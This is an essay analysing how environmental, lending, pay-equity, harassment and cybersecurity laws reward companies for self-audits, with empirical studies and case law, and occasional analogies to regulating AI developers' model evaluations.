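Fewer inspections make sense if disclosure identifies companies that are policing themselves. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2008) tested whether it does at facilities covered by the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution. On average, facilities that disclosed a violation and committed to policing themselves later had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and regulators inspected them less. Toffel and Short found clear evidence of improvement only at facilities with clean records, not at those with a history of violations.

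To account for selection, the study matched facilities that disclosed violations with similar ones that did not, and compared how each group changed over time. This controls for recorded differences between facilities, such as size and past violations, and for any that stay constant over time. It can't rule out that a new manager disclosed the old violations and would have cleaned up the plant anyway. The version published in the Journal of Law and Economics in 2011 concluded that facilities that disclosed did improve their compliance and environmental performance, which justified the lighter scrutiny.

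The two studies disagree about which facilities regulators rewarded. Stafford found that inspections fell most at facilities with poor records, while Toffel and Short found that regulators eased scrutiny only at those with good records. The studies covered different programs and used different methods, and hazardous waste inspectors may have behaved differently from air pollution inspectors. If Stafford is right, regulators gave the most relief to the kind of facilities where Toffel and Short found no improvement.

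In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Short and Toffel asked when a promise to self-police leads to real changes. They compared facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act that had made this promise with others that had not, over the period from 1993 to 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and if they had promised without an explicit threat of punishment. Those with poor compliance records were less likely to follow through.

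This complicates the finding that enforcement encourages disclosure. Inspections seem to help, but companies that promise to audit themselves under direct threat are less likely to follow through. Settlements that require companies to audit themselves are now widespread, and Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else* reports Short's conclusion that these requirements don't help. James Salzman, a law professor and former corporate environmental manager, told the magazine that audits need the support of senior managers, who are less likely to give it "at gunpoint". Selection may partly explain the difference between threatened companies and others, because companies that regulators threaten tend to have worse problems already. Accounting for past violations reduces this bias but may not eliminate it.

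### The amnesty for unreported chemical studies

EPA obtained far more serious information from an amnesty it announced in February 1991, four years before the Audit Policy. Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act requires chemical companies to tell EPA immediately if they learn that a product may pose a substantial risk to health or the environment. EPA believed that many had not done so, and it invited companies to search their files and hand over what they should already have reported.

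Companies that joined agreed to pay $15,000 for each late study of effects on people and $6,000 for every other late study, up to a total of $1 million per company. The ordinary maximum was $25,000 for each day of violation, so a single study that was a year late could in theory have cost more than $9 million.

The cap gave companies with the most unreported studies a strong reason to hand over all of them. At $6,000 per study, a company reached the $1 million cap with its 167th study and paid nothing for any after that. Holding back a study was risky because EPA could still seek ordinary penalties for it.

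Companies handed in more than 10,000 studies. Unlike the manufacturers in Wagner's argument, these companies had run tests, or at least had the results. They had withheld evidence of possible dangers that the law required them to report to the regulator.

The number does not show how many chemicals were dangerous. Companies and EPA disagreed about what counted as a substantial risk, and once a company had reached the cap, it had an incentive to include doubtful studies. But joining was voluntary, so a company confident that nobody would find its studies could stay out. EPA did not compare participants with companies that stayed out, so nobody can tell how much those companies withheld.

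Failing to hand over a study is a reporting violation, the category that made up most of the minor disclosures under the Audit Policy. The chemical companies' violations were more serious than GTE's because the missing reports contained evidence that their products might harm people, whereas GTE had failed to report batteries.

The amnesty's goal was also easier to achieve than the Audit Policy's. The studies already existed, so EPA only had to make companies better off handing them over than hiding them, without persuading anyone to look for new dangers. A similar offer to AI developers could get them to disclose old test results if the law already required them to report those results, but it would not encourage new testing. If developers came to expect further amnesties, they might also delay reporting until the next one.

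## State laws that keep environmental audits secret or grant immunity

In 1993, Oregon made companies' environmental audits confidential, a protection EPA had refused to offer. Other states followed, and many also waived penalties for violations that companies found and disclosed. Hester (2022), in *Privilege by Design*, counts 27 states that have enacted at least one of these protections, most of them between 1994 and 1998. Hester is a law professor who has worked on audit disputes and supports a privilege for audits.

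An audit privilege lets a company keep its findings secret, while an immunity law waives the penalty for a violation only if the company reports it to the state. According to EPA's *State Audit Privilege and Immunity Laws & Self-Disclosure Laws and Policies*, 20 of the 27 states enacted both, four, including Oregon, enacted only a privilege, and three enacted only immunity.

About two dozen states appear to have such a law now. Idaho, Illinois, Montana and New Hampshire repealed their laws or let them expire, and Arizona's never took effect because its legislature did not fund the program. That leaves 22 of the original 27, and North Dakota and Louisiana have since passed audit laws.

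### How the Texas law works

Texas enacted both audit secrecy and immunity in 1995. Suppose a Texas chemical plant audits itself and finds solvent leaking from a storage tank toward a neighbor's well. Under the Texas Health and Safety Code's *Scope of Privilege* (2017), the neighbor cannot demand the audit report for a lawsuit, and the state cannot use it to impose a fine. A state inspector who visits the plant may not ask to see the report. If someone disputes the privilege, the plant has to show that it applies.

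Under the Texas Health and Safety Code's *Nonprivileged Materials* (2017), the privilege does not cover information that environmental or safety law requires the plant to collect or report, anything a regulator learns by its own observation or sampling, or information from a source not involved in preparing the audit report. If the law required the plant to report the leak, the neighbor could use that report. Otherwise, the neighbor could test the well but would need other evidence of when the leak began and how long managers had known about it.

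A company also loses the privilege if it claims it for a fraudulent purpose, or if the report shows a violation that the company did not promptly begin to fix and diligently work to correct. *Tex. Health & Safety Code Section 1101.104* puts the burden of proving this on whoever wants the report. The neighbor must therefore prove that a document they have never read shows an unrepaired violation. Oregon's statute eases this difficulty by letting a judge read the report in private before deciding whether to release it.

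The *Environmental Audit Privilege and Qualified Disclosure Act*, a model bill for state legislators from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), lets companies keep environmental audits secret but denies this privilege to those that willfully disregard or repeatedly violate environmental law.

To get immunity in Texas, a plant must notify the regulator before the audit starts and say which part of the facility it will examine, when the audit will begin and what it will cover. The plant must then disclose any violation it finds. The immunity applies only to penalties, so a neighbor can still sue for damages, and the disclosure may help the neighbor do so. The plant can therefore either fix the violation in secret or disclose it and avoid a fine.

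In 2019, the Texas environmental agency received 2,421 notices of planned audits and 839 disclosures of violations, according to Hester. The figures do not match individual audits to disclosures, but many audits probably led to none. Some companies presumably found no violations, and others may have fixed problems and kept them secret under the privilege. A similar notice rule for AI evaluations would at least let a regulator see which developers test often and never report a flaw.

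### EPA's threat to state programs

States run many federal environmental programs on EPA's behalf, and EPA approves a state's program only if the state has enough authority to enforce it. This requirement gave EPA a way to fight the audit laws. Herman, Perciasepe and colleagues, all senior EPA officials, warned the agency's regional administrators in a memo that some of these laws restricted states' power to collect penalties, order companies to stop violations or obtain the information needed to check compliance.

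States could have audit laws but had to keep certain powers. Waste360's *Self-Audits Inspire Leniency From States* reports that EPA would not accept a privilege that took away all of officials' authority to gather necessary information, particularly for criminal cases. The agency also objected to laws that limited the public's right to learn about violations or to sue over violations of federal law.

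The threat, which critics called "delegation blackmail", worked without EPA ever withdrawing a state's program over an audit law. EPA's list shows that 22 of the 27 states changed their statutes, had their attorneys general issue clarifications or signed agreements with EPA to meet federal requirements. Texas and Michigan both amended their laws in 1997. The Texas privilege now applies only in civil and administrative cases, so it does not keep a report from criminal prosecutors. EPA's opposition was still a concern in 2017, when a witness told the North Dakota Legislature that Texas had needed to change its law to satisfy EPA, and that the state did not want to "go crossways" with the agency.

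A state privilege may also fail in federal court. Under Rule 501 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, federal courts apply state privileges to state-law claims but decide for themselves which privileges to recognize for federal claims. Adams and Reese's *Scope of privilege for environmental compliance audits* describes a Clean Air Act lawsuit in which the defendants tried to use the Texas privilege to withhold emissions test reports and parts of their permit documents. The court refused to let them, relying heavily on EPA's opposition to such privileges.

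The privilege is therefore more reliable against a neighbor suing for damages under state law than against EPA or environmental groups suing under federal law. But the neighbor has no inspectors and cannot demand records outside a lawsuit. Hester warns that disclosing a violation to EPA, which a company must do to get the agency's lower fines, may jeopardize the state privilege.

Hester argues that federal courts should recognize their own audit privilege. The main precedent is *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), in which the Supreme Court protected conversations between psychotherapists and patients, partly because all 50 states already did so. Hester counts 46 states with some protection for audits. But that total includes states that merely reduce fines, so it is weak evidence that nearly all states want to keep audits secret.

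Nobody appears to have counted how often companies have invoked state environmental audit privileges in court. Companies may use them rarely, but a privilege can also protect an audit report without a court ruling if it deters an opponent from asking for the report.

### Whether the laws produced more audits

Supporters expected the laws to lead more companies to audit themselves. In 1998, the National Conference of State Legislatures published a survey of environmental managers at 988 factories in more than 30 states. *National Conference of State Legislatures Study Finds That State Environmental Audit Laws...* (Stoner and Miller, 1999) reports the results. Stoner and Miller both worked for EPA, which paid for the survey but did not design the questions or conduct the interviews.

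| Factories in states with | Auditing four years earlier | Auditing at the time of the survey | Auditing factories that had ever disclosed a violation found in an audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A privilege and immunity law | 74% | 78% | 28% |
| A policy but no law | 76% | 82% | 29% |
| Neither | 73% | 80% | 29% |

None of the differences in auditing rates was statistically significant. Among managers who knew that their state had a law, 62% said it had not affected their company's audit program and 27% said it had a minor effect.

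Only 41% of the factories approached took part, and those with audit programs may have been more willing to answer. All of them had major permits and reported their toxic releases to EPA, so they already had strong reasons to audit. The laws might have had more effect on smaller companies. The survey also grouped privilege and immunity together and did not measure the candor of audits, which supporters of secrecy say privilege improves.

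Khanna and Widyawati (2011), in *Fostering Regulatory Compliance*, likewise found that state audit laws had no significant effect on whether companies audited. Their sample, drawn from the S&P 500, also consisted of large companies. Past inspections and the threat of liability for contaminated sites did make auditing more likely.

Immunity laws have a clearer advantage over privilege laws on only one outcome, disclosure. Short and Toffel found some evidence that immunity laws encouraged disclosure to EPA, but none that privilege laws did. Immunity directly rewards companies that disclose, while privilege protects companies that stay silent. The survey of factories found no such effect, but it did not look at immunity separately.

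### Whether the laws reduced violations

*Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?* (Stafford, 2005) studied about 9,500 large producers and handlers of hazardous waste from 1992 to 2001. It counted a facility as violating the rules in a given year if an inspector found at least one violation. Because this measure misses violations at facilities that nobody inspected, Stafford estimated the chances of an inspection and of a violation together, accounting for each facility's activities, its record and the state where it was located.

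The results for a typical facility, adding one protection at a time, were:

| Protections in force | Chance of inspection in a year | Chance of a violation in a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 21% |
| EPA's Audit Policy | 31% | 18% |
| Also a state privilege | 28% | 15% |
| Also state immunity | 32% | 16% |
| Also a state self-disclosure policy | 22% | 12% |

Audit privilege was associated with fewer violations, even though inspections also became less likely. Stafford suggests that the privilege encouraged companies to audit and fix problems. Immunity was associated with slightly more violations, but this result is weak. Stafford reports it as statistically significant at the 5% level, although the estimate is only about 1.5 times its standard error, which is too small to be significant at that level.

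Concealment could also explain the result on privilege. The study counts violations that inspectors found, and inspectors who cannot read audit reports may find fewer of them. The data cannot distinguish this from better compliance. The effects of the two protections are also hard to separate, because few states had only one of them. Stafford counted five states with privilege alone and one, Rhode Island, with immunity alone, while EPA's list has three with immunity alone.

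Khanna and Widyawati reached the opposite conclusion about privilege in a study of compliance with the Clean Air Act. Facilities that audited were more likely to comply, but facilities in states with a privilege were less likely to. Immunity had no significant effect. One possible reason for the lower compliance in privilege states is that secrecy makes it safer to leave a violation uncorrected, although a company that does so is supposed to lose the privilege.

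Khanna and Widyawati estimated the decision to audit and the likelihood of compliance together to account for companies' choice to audit. Their method does not account for states' choice to pass a privilege law. If industries with many violations lobbied hardest for secrecy, states with the privilege would have worse compliance even if the privilege did no harm.

Guerrero and Innes measured toxic pollution instead of violations, and found that privilege tended to reduce pollution while sweeping immunity increased it. Pollution figures do not depend on what an inspector notices, so this result somewhat supports Stafford's more favorable view of privilege. It is also the best reason to worry about immunity, which may weaken a company's incentive to fix problems, much as the full defense did in the worked example.

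The studies disagree about privilege, and none finds that immunity improved compliance. They covered different kinds of pollution and different companies, so the effect of privilege may vary across them. The effect may also be too small to measure reliably with a few dozen states that passed their laws within a few years of each other.

### Whether the audits themselves helped

Both protections assume that audits improve compliance. *Do Environmental Audits Improve Long-term Compliance* (Evans, Liu and Stafford, 2011) tested this with hazardous waste facilities in Michigan. Like Texas, Michigan requires companies to give notice of an audit if they want immunity, so the notices showed which facilities had planned audits. The researchers found no significant long-term effect of auditing on compliance or on the chance of an inspection.

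Facilities with poor compliance records were less likely to audit, so the law seems to have attracted mostly facilities that needed it less. The study estimated the chances of an audit, an inspection and compliance together to keep this selection from distorting the result. It would still miss companies that audited without giving notice. An audit may also have fixed a violation at once without changing how the facility behaved years later. Because every facility was in Michigan, the study cannot show what the state's privilege or immunity achieved.

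Khanna and Widyawati may have found a more favorable result for audits partly because they relied on parent companies' answers to a survey about their environmental programs, while the Michigan study used audit notices from individual facilities. *Firm Decision-making Structure and Compliance with Environmental Regulations* (Evans, Liu and Stafford, 2012) explored this difference using Michigan facilities covered by the Clean Air Act. Of 171 companies with more than one facility, 155 gave audit notices for all of their facilities or for none. The estimated effect of audits on compliance depended on whether the analysis accounted for how companies made these decisions. The evidence therefore doesn't firmly establish either that audits improve compliance or that they have no effect.

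### Whether audits need secrecy

The case for secrecy is that managers will not look hard for violations, or write frankly about them, if the report could become evidence against the company. Hester adds that the public loses little through secrecy, because many of the damaging reports would not exist without it. The Supreme Court used the same reasoning for psychotherapy in *Jaffee*, and Hester admits that this reasoning is extremely difficult to prove.

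Companies had some reason to fear that regulators would use their audits against them. In the 1995 Price Waterhouse survey, 12% of companies said regulators had done so with audit results the companies had disclosed voluntarily. One-fifth of the companies that did not audit gave this fear as their main reason. Hester also describes a 2010 case in which the federal workplace safety agency used BP's own audits of an Ohio refinery to identify violations and sought up to $3 million in fines. An administrative judge called this a "blatant contravention" of the agency's policy on audits, but the case went ahead with reduced fines.

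If a privilege removed the fear that regulators might obtain an audit report and use it against the company, companies in states with audit laws should worry less. The 1998 survey asked factories that did not audit whether this fear was a very important reason. In states with a law, 47% said yes, compared with 57% in states with neither a law nor a policy. But the figure was lowest, at 36%, in states with only a policy. These differences could be due to chance, because only about a fifth of the factories did not audit and the groups were therefore small. Even so, the results provide little evidence that companies need a statutory privilege to feel safe.

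EPA also obtained disclosures without promising secrecy. In 1996, it wrote to 22 Midwestern steel companies, offering lower penalties if they audited themselves and warning that inspections would follow in 1997. Stoner and Miller report that 12 disclosed violations. EPA had no comparison group and combined the offer with a threat, but the result fits the wider evidence that inspections encourage disclosure.

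Opponents argue that secrecy keeps facts from people who need them. ALEC Exposed's *Uniform State Environmental Audit Privilege Act Exposed*, a page by critics of ALEC, gives the example of an energy company whose audit shows it is poisoning groundwater. A person who drank the water could not use the audit in a lawsuit. Prosecutors might obtain parts of it, but only if they brought a criminal case, and the parts they released might not help the injured person.

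Studies of these laws looked at audits, disclosures, inspections, violations or pollution. No data show how many injured people dropped or lost a claim because a report stayed secret. State regulators also could not say much about what they were missing, since in 1998 they generally did not know how many companies were auditing.

Hester argues that nearly two decades of privilege laws have neither weakened enforcement nor reduced the public's access to information. For this, Hester cites only a 1996 report, published when the oldest of the laws was three years old, so it cannot support a claim about two decades. Hester argues more convincingly that a field experiment is needed because nobody has comprehensive data on how secrecy affects companies' behavior.

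The case for an audit privilege currently rests mainly on the results of Stafford and of Guerrero and Innes, and nobody has measured what injured people lose under one. That loss could be greater with AI than with pollution. People who live near a polluter can have their wells tested for solvent, but a person harmed by an AI model may have no access to the version that caused the harm, and the developer's own evaluation may be the only record of how it behaved.

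## Self-tests and the harassment defense in discrimination law

State audit laws can let a company keep its whole report on its own compliance secret. In 1996, Congress gave lenders a narrower privilege that covers only tests that create new evidence of discrimination, and lenders keep it only if they correct what they find. Massachusetts gives employers a defense against discrimination claims if they review their own pay, and the Supreme Court created one for employers that take care to prevent harassment. The harassment defense does not require a test, but researchers have studied it much more, and their findings bear on any law under which courts judge a company by its procedures.

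### Mystery shoppers at the bank

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. It makes the results of a lender's self-test privileged but leaves regulators to define "self-test." The Federal Reserve wrote the definition in 1997, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took over the rule in 2011.

Under CFPB's *§ 1002.15 Incentives for self-testing and self-correction*, a test qualifies only if the lender designs and uses it specifically to check its compliance with the Act. The test must also produce facts the lender could not get from its loan files or other credit records. A customer satisfaction survey that happens to reveal discrimination does not qualify.

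The standard example is mystery shopping in matched pairs. Suppose a bank sends 20 pairs of shoppers to one branch to ask about a mortgage, each pair made up of a Black shopper and a white shopper with the same invented income, debts and credit score. The loan officer mentions a discount program only to the white shopper in nine pairs, only to the Black shopper in one, and treats both alike in the other ten. If race made no difference, a split at least as uneven as nine to one would occur only about 2% of the time. No loan file would show the pattern, because none of the shoppers applied for a loan.

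If the results show that a violation more likely than not occurred, the bank must take corrective action to keep them privileged. It has to treat the shoppers as if they were real applicants, so it cannot dismiss the results by arguing that nobody lost a loan. It must identify the likely cause and extent of the violation and take steps reasonably likely to remedy the cause and effects. For example, it might retrain or discipline the loan officers and change how the branch presents the discount.

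Mystery shopping mainly benefits future customers, because the bank does not have to compensate the shoppers or search its files for real customers who never heard about the discount. If it had instead surveyed actual applicants and found a woman it had wrongly refused, it would generally have to offer her the loan and pay her losses.

Once the bank has taken these steps, regulators and applicants cannot use the results to prove a violation of the Act. They can still find out when and how the bank ran the test and what the test covered. If they prove a violation with other evidence, they can use the results to help set the penalty or remedy. The privilege does not apply to a lawsuit brought only under state law.

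### Why loan-file statistics do not count

Suppose the bank instead analyzes 10,000 old mortgage applications and finds that it refused Black applicants more often than white applicants with similar finances. The analysis may be more revealing than the mystery shopping, but the privilege does not cover it because the information came from existing files.

Most of the lenders that commented on the proposed rule wanted a broader definition of a self-test. According to the Federal Reserve Board's *Equal Credit Opportunity* (1997), they argued that reviewing actual loans was the most effective way to monitor compliance, and that mystery shopping was relatively expensive and did not suit credit cards, car loans or lenders without branches. These were good objections, since the privilege does not cover most of what happens after a customer applies.

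The Board rejected proposals for a broader privilege mainly because banks were already reviewing their loan files. Other bank regulators told it that most large banks did some kind of self-evaluation without any privilege. The Board admitted that it could not tell whether a broader privilege would produce more reviews or only hide those that banks would have done anyway. The Justice Department wanted to study the effects of a narrow privilege before considering a broader one.

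The Board thus tried to limit protection to tests that lenders would otherwise have little reason to run. A similar AI law might protect a new evaluation of a model but not an analysis of the developer's existing usage logs. But the secret results would often be the only evidence of their kind.

The rule also makes the privilege harder to abuse. Lenders must keep their test records for 25 months even if they never claim the privilege. Some had asked to discard the records in that case, which would have let them destroy bad results instead of acting on them. Lenders also wanted courts to accept any correction made in good faith. The Board refused, so a judge can read the results in private and decide whether the lender did enough.

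A bank loses the privilege if it cites the results in its defense, so it cannot quote the favorable parts of a test and withhold the rest. But it also loses the privilege if it voluntarily shows any of the results to a regulator. A bank that is unsure how to fix a problem therefore cannot share its findings with its regulator without exposing them to applicants who might sue. The Federal Reserve Board thought an exception would be useful, but the housing department, which had to issue a matching rule for home loans, believed the law did not allow one.

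### A privilege with less to protect against

Nobody appears to have published figures on how many lenders run self-tests or claim the privilege. The Board suggested in 1997 that regulators might review the rule after several years, but without such figures they could not tell whether it had increased testing.

The latest amendments, in CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), change what creditors can be held liable for but do not change the self-test privilege. They end liability under the Act for disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral policy disadvantages one group without a good enough reason. They also narrow the ban on discouraging people from applying, which now covers statements of an intent to discriminate but not statements that merely leave a bad impression. The amendments took effect on July 21, 2026, according to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection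 Bureau* (2026).

The narrower ban on discouragement probably matters more for mystery shopping, which mostly examines how lenders treat people before they apply. Enforcement has weakened too. The law firm Venable's summary, *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), reports that the agency had already stopped using disparate impact and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. As in the worked example above, a lender that faces a smaller threat has less reason to test, no matter how generous the privilege is.

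Mortgage lenders can still face disparate-impact claims, because the Supreme Court has held that the Fair Housing Act allows them. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* (2026), written by consumer advocates, argues that the new rule contradicts 50 years of consistent authority from Congress, courts and regulators.

### Pay reviews in Massachusetts

In 2018, Massachusetts became the first state to give employers a defense to pay discrimination claims if they had evaluated their own pay, according to Kimball (2023), in *The New Massachusetts Equal Pay Law*. Under the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 105A*, the employer must have completed a good-faith evaluation within the three years before the lawsuit, and the evaluation must have been reasonable in detail and scope for the employer's size. The employer must also show reasonable progress toward eliminating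 any pay gaps between men and women doing comparable work.

An employer that meets all these conditions owes nothing. If it acted in good faith and made progress but cannot show that the evaluation was reasonable in detail and scope, it owes the unpaid wages but not the equal amount that the law normally adds. Suppose an employer underpaid a woman by $10,000 a year for two years. It would ordinarily owe her $40,000 plus her lawyers' fees. The partial defense would reduce the $40,000 to $20,000, and the full defense would reduce it to zero.

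The partial defense is better designed than the full defense. It resembles Pfaff and Sanchirico's proposal to fine companies less if they have investigated, and the employee still receives the wages she is owed. The full defense can deny those wages to a woman whose underpayment the evaluation missed, which gives employers a reason to prefer an evaluation that finds little. The requirements of good faith and reasonable scope are supposed to prevent this.

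The statute bars courts from drawing an adverse inference against employers that never evaluated their pay. It also bars employees from using an evaluation as evidence of violations that occurred before it was completed or within six months afterward. The six months become two years if the employer has begun carrying out a plan to close any pay gaps.

The Massachusetts defense gives employers credit for examining their existing payroll records, whereas the lending rule gives lenders a privilege only for tests that produce information their records do not contain. In guidance, the state attorney general calls statistical analysis the best way to find pay gaps, according to Seyfarth's *Mass-Peculiarities* (2025), a guide by a law firm that represents employers.

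### The case of the nursing investigator

Lauren Woodward investigated complaints against nurses for a Massachusetts state agency, which hired her in 2015 at about $65,000 a year. In 2019 and 2020, the agency hired two men for the same job at about $83,000 and $88,000, more than Woodward was earning by then. The agency said the men had decades of relevant experience in law enforcement. Woodward's lawyers, LeBlanc and Petrone (2026), wrote in *Appellant's Application for Further Appellate Review* that the men relied on her for help with basic nursing concepts, and that the agency's director had wanted more men because there was "less drama with males".

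In November 2019, the agency reviewed its pay and identified seven employees with possibly unlawful gaps. Woodward was not among them. She sued seven months later and lost without a trial. On December 31, 2025, the state's Appeals Court upheld that result because the agency had qualified for the full defense, without considering whether the agency had underpaid her.

Her lawyers argued that the agency should have flagged her under its own guidelines, since men and women held the same job at different salaries. They complained that the court never decided whether the review was reasonable in detail and scope. The order does focus on the timing of the review, the agency's good faith and the raises it gave.

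But Woodward lost partly because of how her side handled the case. She gave no substantive answer when the agency asked why its review did not qualify for the defense, and her lawyers did not list the review among the topics for questioning the agency's witness. The court acknowledged that the defense "might well be in dispute" on a different record. The order is not binding precedent, and the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court (2026) declined to hear the case. The order is therefore weak evidence that courts will accept a shallow review, but it shows that an employer can win without any court examining how thorough its review was.

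The defense can also cover pay decisions made after the review. If the agency hired the second man in 2020, as the court's account suggests, a review completed in November 2019 could not have compared his salary with Woodward's. This problem would be worse under a law that gave AI developers three years of protection for one evaluation, because developers replace their models much more often.

There is also some doubt about whether the agency gave the raises. The Appeals Court found abundant evidence that it did, but the agency's witness did not know whether it ever had. Seyfarth's *Mass. Appeals Court* (2026) says there is a real question about whether the evidence showed that the raises were given. The trial judge had considered it enough that the agency proposed them.

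### What employers did with the defense

No figures seem to exist on how many Massachusetts employers have evaluated their pay or raised anyone's wages as a result. Employers do not have to file their evaluations with the state. The overall wage gap is a poor substitute because it includes differences between jobs, which the law does not address. The Commonwealth of Massachusetts put women's earnings at 84.3% of men's in 2018, and its current web page, *Equal Pay in Massachusetts*, gives 83%, but the two figures may not measure the same thing.

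Duane Morris' *Massachusetts Appeals Court Affirms Power of Pay Equity Self-Evaluations* (2026) recommends that employers begin their audits under attorney-client privilege, so that unfavorable early results stay out of document discovery. The firm writes that this matters most if the employer decides against a further audit that it would have to disclose. An employer could then try several statistical models in private and show a court only the one that made its pay look fairest. Under the attorney general's guidance, a review designed to reach a predetermined result will probably not count as good faith, but an employee would struggle to prove that design without seeing the discarded models.

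Employers also have a legitimate reason for caution. Seyfarth's *Mass-Peculiarities* (2022) points out that a review that protects an employer in Massachusetts could be used as evidence against it under federal law, which has no similar defense. Oregon and Colorado offer less protection than Massachusetts, since pay audits there can limit damages but do not defeat a claim, according to Nilan Johnson's *Massachusetts Appeals Court Ruling Highlights Power of Equal Pay Safe Harbor Defenses* (2026).

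### The defense for employers sued over harassment

In June 1998, the Supreme Court decided two cases about sexual harassment by supervisors, *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* and *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth*. It held that an employer is liable if the harassment leads to a concrete job action, such as dismissal or demotion. If it does not, the employer has an affirmative defense with two parts:

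- It took reasonable care to prevent harassment and to correct it promptly.
- The employee unreasonably failed to use the employer's complaint procedure or to avoid the harm in some other way.

Suppose a supervisor repeatedly makes sexual remarks to a saleswoman but never affects her pay or position. The company has given all its staff a policy explaining how to complain. The company can probably use the defense if she says nothing for a year without good reason. But if she complains promptly through the right channel, it usually cannot prove the second part of the defense, even if it responds well.

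The Court wanted employers to prevent harassment and employees to report it early. But the second part of the defense can also reward an employer for a complaint procedure that nobody trusts. If employees stay silent because they expect retaliation, the employer learns less about the harassment and can use their silence against them in court, unless the court accepts that it was reasonable.

### How a policy became proof of care

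Sociologists had already noticed that judges gave employers credit for having such procedures. In *When Organizations Rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) studied a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. For each opinion, they coded whether the judge mentioned the company's formal structures, such as a grievance procedure or an anti-discrimination policy, and whether the judge treated them as relevant to the claim. They also coded whether the judge deferred to a structure, inferring compliance from its presence without examining whether it worked.

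Deference became more common over time. It was most likely when the plaintiff had little power and when the judge had to decide something nobody could observe directly, such as a company's motives. Edelman and colleagues argue that companies helped define what the law required of them. Employers adopted grievance procedures, the procedures became standard, and judges came to regard these standard procedures as evidence of fairness. In the 1932 tugboat case described above, by contrast, the court refused to accept common practice as proof of care.

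The sample covers all kinds of employment discrimination and ends in 1999, so it includes at most 18 months of opinions under the harassment defense. It also leaves out settled cases, and some of the deferential judges may have reached the right result. Later rulings suggest that at least some courts remained deferential. In *Barrett v. Applied Radiant Energy* (2001), a federal appeals court called the distribution of an anti-harassment policy "compelling proof" of reasonable care. An employee could rebut it only by showing that the employer had acted in bad faith or that the policy was defective or dysfunctional.

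This deference would do little harm if the procedures reliably reduced harassment. Dobbin and Kalev (2019) tested whether they do in *The Promise and Peril of Sexual Harassment Programs*, using data from 805 companies over 32 years. Harassment is hard to measure because many victims never report it. But women often leave their jobs after being harassed, so Dobbin and Kalev reasoned that an effective program should be followed by an increase in women managers.

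Women's representation in management fell both after companies introduced grievance procedures and after they began training all employees about forbidden behavior. Dobbin and Kalev point to surveys in which complaints led to retaliation without satisfying the people who complained, and suggest that the training made men feel accused. In a 2020 article, they reported that the share of managers who were white women fell by more than 5% in the few years after companies started the forbidden-behavior training. Training managers to notice and stop harassment led instead to an increase in women managers.

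Like Toffel and Short's study of air pollution, this one followed the same organizations over time, and it has a similar weakness, because companies may have adopted grievance procedures after a scandal that was already driving women away. The number of women managers is also an indirect measure, and could miss a fall in harassment among other staff. The study still gives courts good reason not to assume that grievance procedures help, though it does not prove that they cause harm.

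Together, the two studies illustrate symbolic compliance. A company can show a judge that it wrote a policy, opened a complaints office and trained its staff. It is much harder to show that harassment declined, so the company can receive the same legal credit whether or not it did. The personnel managers who design the programs may sincerely believe in them, and without a measure of harassment they have little chance of discovering that a program has failed.

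### When courts look behind the policy

Some procedures help, and courts reject empty ones. Dobbin and Kalev's manager-training result is evidence that a legal incentive could help if it favored the right program. They also found that anti-harassment programs generally worked better in companies that already had more women managers, though with signs of backlash against some groups of women.

In *Faragher*, two supervisors harassed a lifeguard, Beth Ann Faragher, and other women. The city of Boca Raton, which employed her, had a policy against sexual harassment but had never distributed it to the beach staff. The Supreme Court held that the city had not taken reasonable care, so it could not use the defense.

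Lower courts have also examined how policies worked in practice. In *EEOC v. Management Hospitality of Racine* (2012), a federal appeals court upheld a verdict for teenage servers at a restaurant. The restaurant had a policy and a complaint procedure, but managers had ignored the servers' complaints. In *Minarsky v. Susquehanna County* (2018), another appeals court sent a case back for trial even though the employee had not reported the harassment for years. It held that a jury could find the employee's fear of reporting reasonable, partly because the county knew about the supervisor's earlier behavior and had done little to stop it.

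These cases show that judges do not automatically defer to a policy, but not how often they examine whether it works in practice. Edelman and colleagues' random sample is better evidence of how common deference was, though the rate may have changed since 1999.

The successful plaintiffs could also point to failures by their employers that a court could easily see, such as a policy never distributed to beach employees or managers who ignored complaints. A judge would find it much harder to tell whether a properly run procedure reduces harassment, a question Dobbin and Kalev needed decades of data from hundreds of companies to answer. Similarly, a court assessing an AI developer's tests could easily check that a red team had access to the model and that managers read the team's report, but it would struggle to tell whether the test was hard enough to find a serious flaw.

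## Cybersecurity safe harbors and confidential breach investigations

Since 2018, Ohio and several other states have tried to ease this problem in cybersecurity by protecting companies that followed a recognized, published security standard before hackers stole their customers' data. After a breach, companies also seek protection by having lawyers run the investigation so that its findings stay confidential. To use a defense like Ohio's, a company has to show a court its security records, whereas confidentiality rewards it for keeping records out of court or never writing them.

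### Which companies and claims the state laws cover

The Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs* gives a company an affirmative defense if it created, maintained and followed a written security program that reasonably conforms to a recognized framework. The law lists the acceptable frameworks, including several from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. The defense defeats tort claims, such as negligence, that blame a data breach on poor security, but customers can still sue for breach of contract.

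Utah and Connecticut generally modeled their laws on Ohio's, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper (2021). Later laws differ more. Quinn Emanuel's *New State-Level Safe Harbor Statutes Attempt to Curb Data Breach Litigation Risks* (2025) compares them, and the main differences are:

| State | Who qualifies | Claims covered | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio (2018) | Any business or college with a qualifying program | Tort claims | Affirmative defense |
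| Utah (2021) | Much the same as Ohio | Tort claims and some others | Affirmative defense |
| Connecticut (2021) | Companies with a qualifying program | Tort claims | No punitive damages |
| Tennessee (2024) | Any private entity, with or without a program | Class actions | No liability unless the company was grossly negligent or worse |
| Texas (2025) | Companies with a qualifying program and fewer than 250 employees | Any suit over a breach | No punitive damages |

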